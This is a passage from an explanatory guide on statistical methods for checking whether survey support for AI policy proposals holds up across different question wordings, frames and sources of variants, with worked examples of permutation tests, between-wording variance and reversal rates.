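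Because of this cancelling, pairs of variants built on the same sentence can give a more precise estimate than pairs of unrelated sentences. For example, "Some people worry that AI could put them out of work" and "Some people worry that AI could put them in danger" share most of their wording, so any effect of "some people worry" should largely cancel in the comparison.

If the variants don't come in pairs, organisers can use a related test. They calculate the average answer to each variant, then repeatedly reshuffle which variants belong to which frame. With three variants per frame there are only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%. With four there are 70, and the smallest is 2.9%. Four variants per frame is therefore the minimum for a p-value below 5%, and organisers will usually need more to have a good chance of detecting a real difference.

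Even if people reliably answer two sets of sentences differently, the consideration those sentences raise may not be the cause. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn about this problem in model-written texts and propose showing each generated text to a randomly chosen respondent. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of politicians from Wikipedia. Biographies that mentioned military service also differed from the others in length, detail and what they said about education and family. Asking a model to add or remove military service doesn't necessarily solve this, because the model may also change other things that tend to go with it.

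Similarly, a model might write longer or more alarming sentences about safety than about jobs. Imai and Nakamura adjust for such differences using the numbers that an openly available model uses internally to represent each text. That may be excessive for a consultation with 20 one-sentence variants. If the organisers have already matched the sentences during their checks, they can instead look at whether any remaining differences in length or tone are associated with the answers.

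### Reporting the spread and any reversal

A single average can hide opposite effects from different wordings. The simulations in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* used 26 wordings of each rule given to the agents. For one rule, half the wordings moved the outcome in the opposite direction from the rest, with effects ranging from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. Each wording appeared in only 5 to 22 configurations, so chance probably widened that range.

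Organisers should therefore publish the result for every variant, but the gap between the highest and lowest can mislead. In the invented survey with 20 variants and 100 people each, the top and bottom results would typically be about 19 points apart even if wording had no effect. A better figure is the standard deviation between wordings after removing sampling error. If the variants' averages have a standard deviation of *s* and each variant has *n* respondents, the estimate is

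*τ*² ≈ *s*² − *σ*²/*n*.

With *s* = 7.05 points and 100 people per variant, this gives 49.7 − 24.7 = 25, so *τ* is five points. A mixed model does a similar calculation and can also handle groups of different sizes. It moves each variant's result towards the overall average, here by about half the distance. A variant with 67% support in the raw data would have an adjusted estimate of about 61%.

Organisers can also use the spread to estimate how often a different wording would reverse the majority. If average support is 55%, *τ* is five points and support across wordings follows a bell curve, about one wording in six would put true support below 50%. Telling a decision-maker that a majority supports the proposal, but that about one in six comparable wordings would produce a minority, is more useful than reporting "55%, plus or minus three".

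Organisers should decide how much a result can shift between variants and still count as frame-robust before they see the answers, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a tolerance that the result meets. The right tolerance depends on the decision. If a company will change a chatbot's behaviour only when at least 60% of people want it, a shift from 62% to 58% matters more than one from 85% to 75%.

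Finding no significant difference between variants doesn't show that they are within the tolerance, as YouGov's small test of pause wordings illustrates. To claim that every listed variant stays within five points of a target, organisers need margins of error that fit inside those five points. Estimating support for one variant to within two points takes about 2,400 people, so ten variants would need about 24,000. Most consultations can't afford that, but they can still report the average, the estimated spread and the likely share of reversals.

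Organisers should take the headline figure from the paraphrases, which are all meant to ask the same question with the same emphasis. An average over reframings depends on the mix of frames, so eight sentences about risks and two about benefits will probably give a different figure from five of each. Organisers should therefore report the results for each frame separately. They should also report polarity reversals separately, because someone who rejects both the proposal and its opposite would count as an opponent under one wording and a supporter under the other.

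Comparing results by source can reveal a slant that all of one source's variants share. For example, suppose another survey measures support for a proposed rule for AI assistants, with five variants from each source and 100 people per variant.

| Who wrote the variants | Support |
|---|---|
| Model A | 60% |
| Model B | 59% |
| People who favour the rule | 57% |
| People who oppose the rule | 44% |
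| All sources | 55% |

If organisers had used only the two models, they would have reported about 60% support and might have taken the models' agreement as confirmation. If results for wordings from the same source vary by about five points, the gap between results for the models' wordings and the opponents' wordings is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table doesn't show which source's questions are slanted. The rule's opponents may have written unfair questions, or the models may have left out an objection that many people find convincing. Reviewers would have to reread the variants to decide, and if they found both sets fair, the organisers couldn't claim that majority support holds across sources.

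Smaller slants are much harder to find. With the same spread between wordings, a survey would need about 10,000 people and 48 variants from each of two sources to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between the sources. A typical consultation could therefore miss a shared bias as large as the one in the earlier example. If organisers publish how many people chose each answer to each variant, others can combine the results with later surveys and look for slants too small for one survey to detect.
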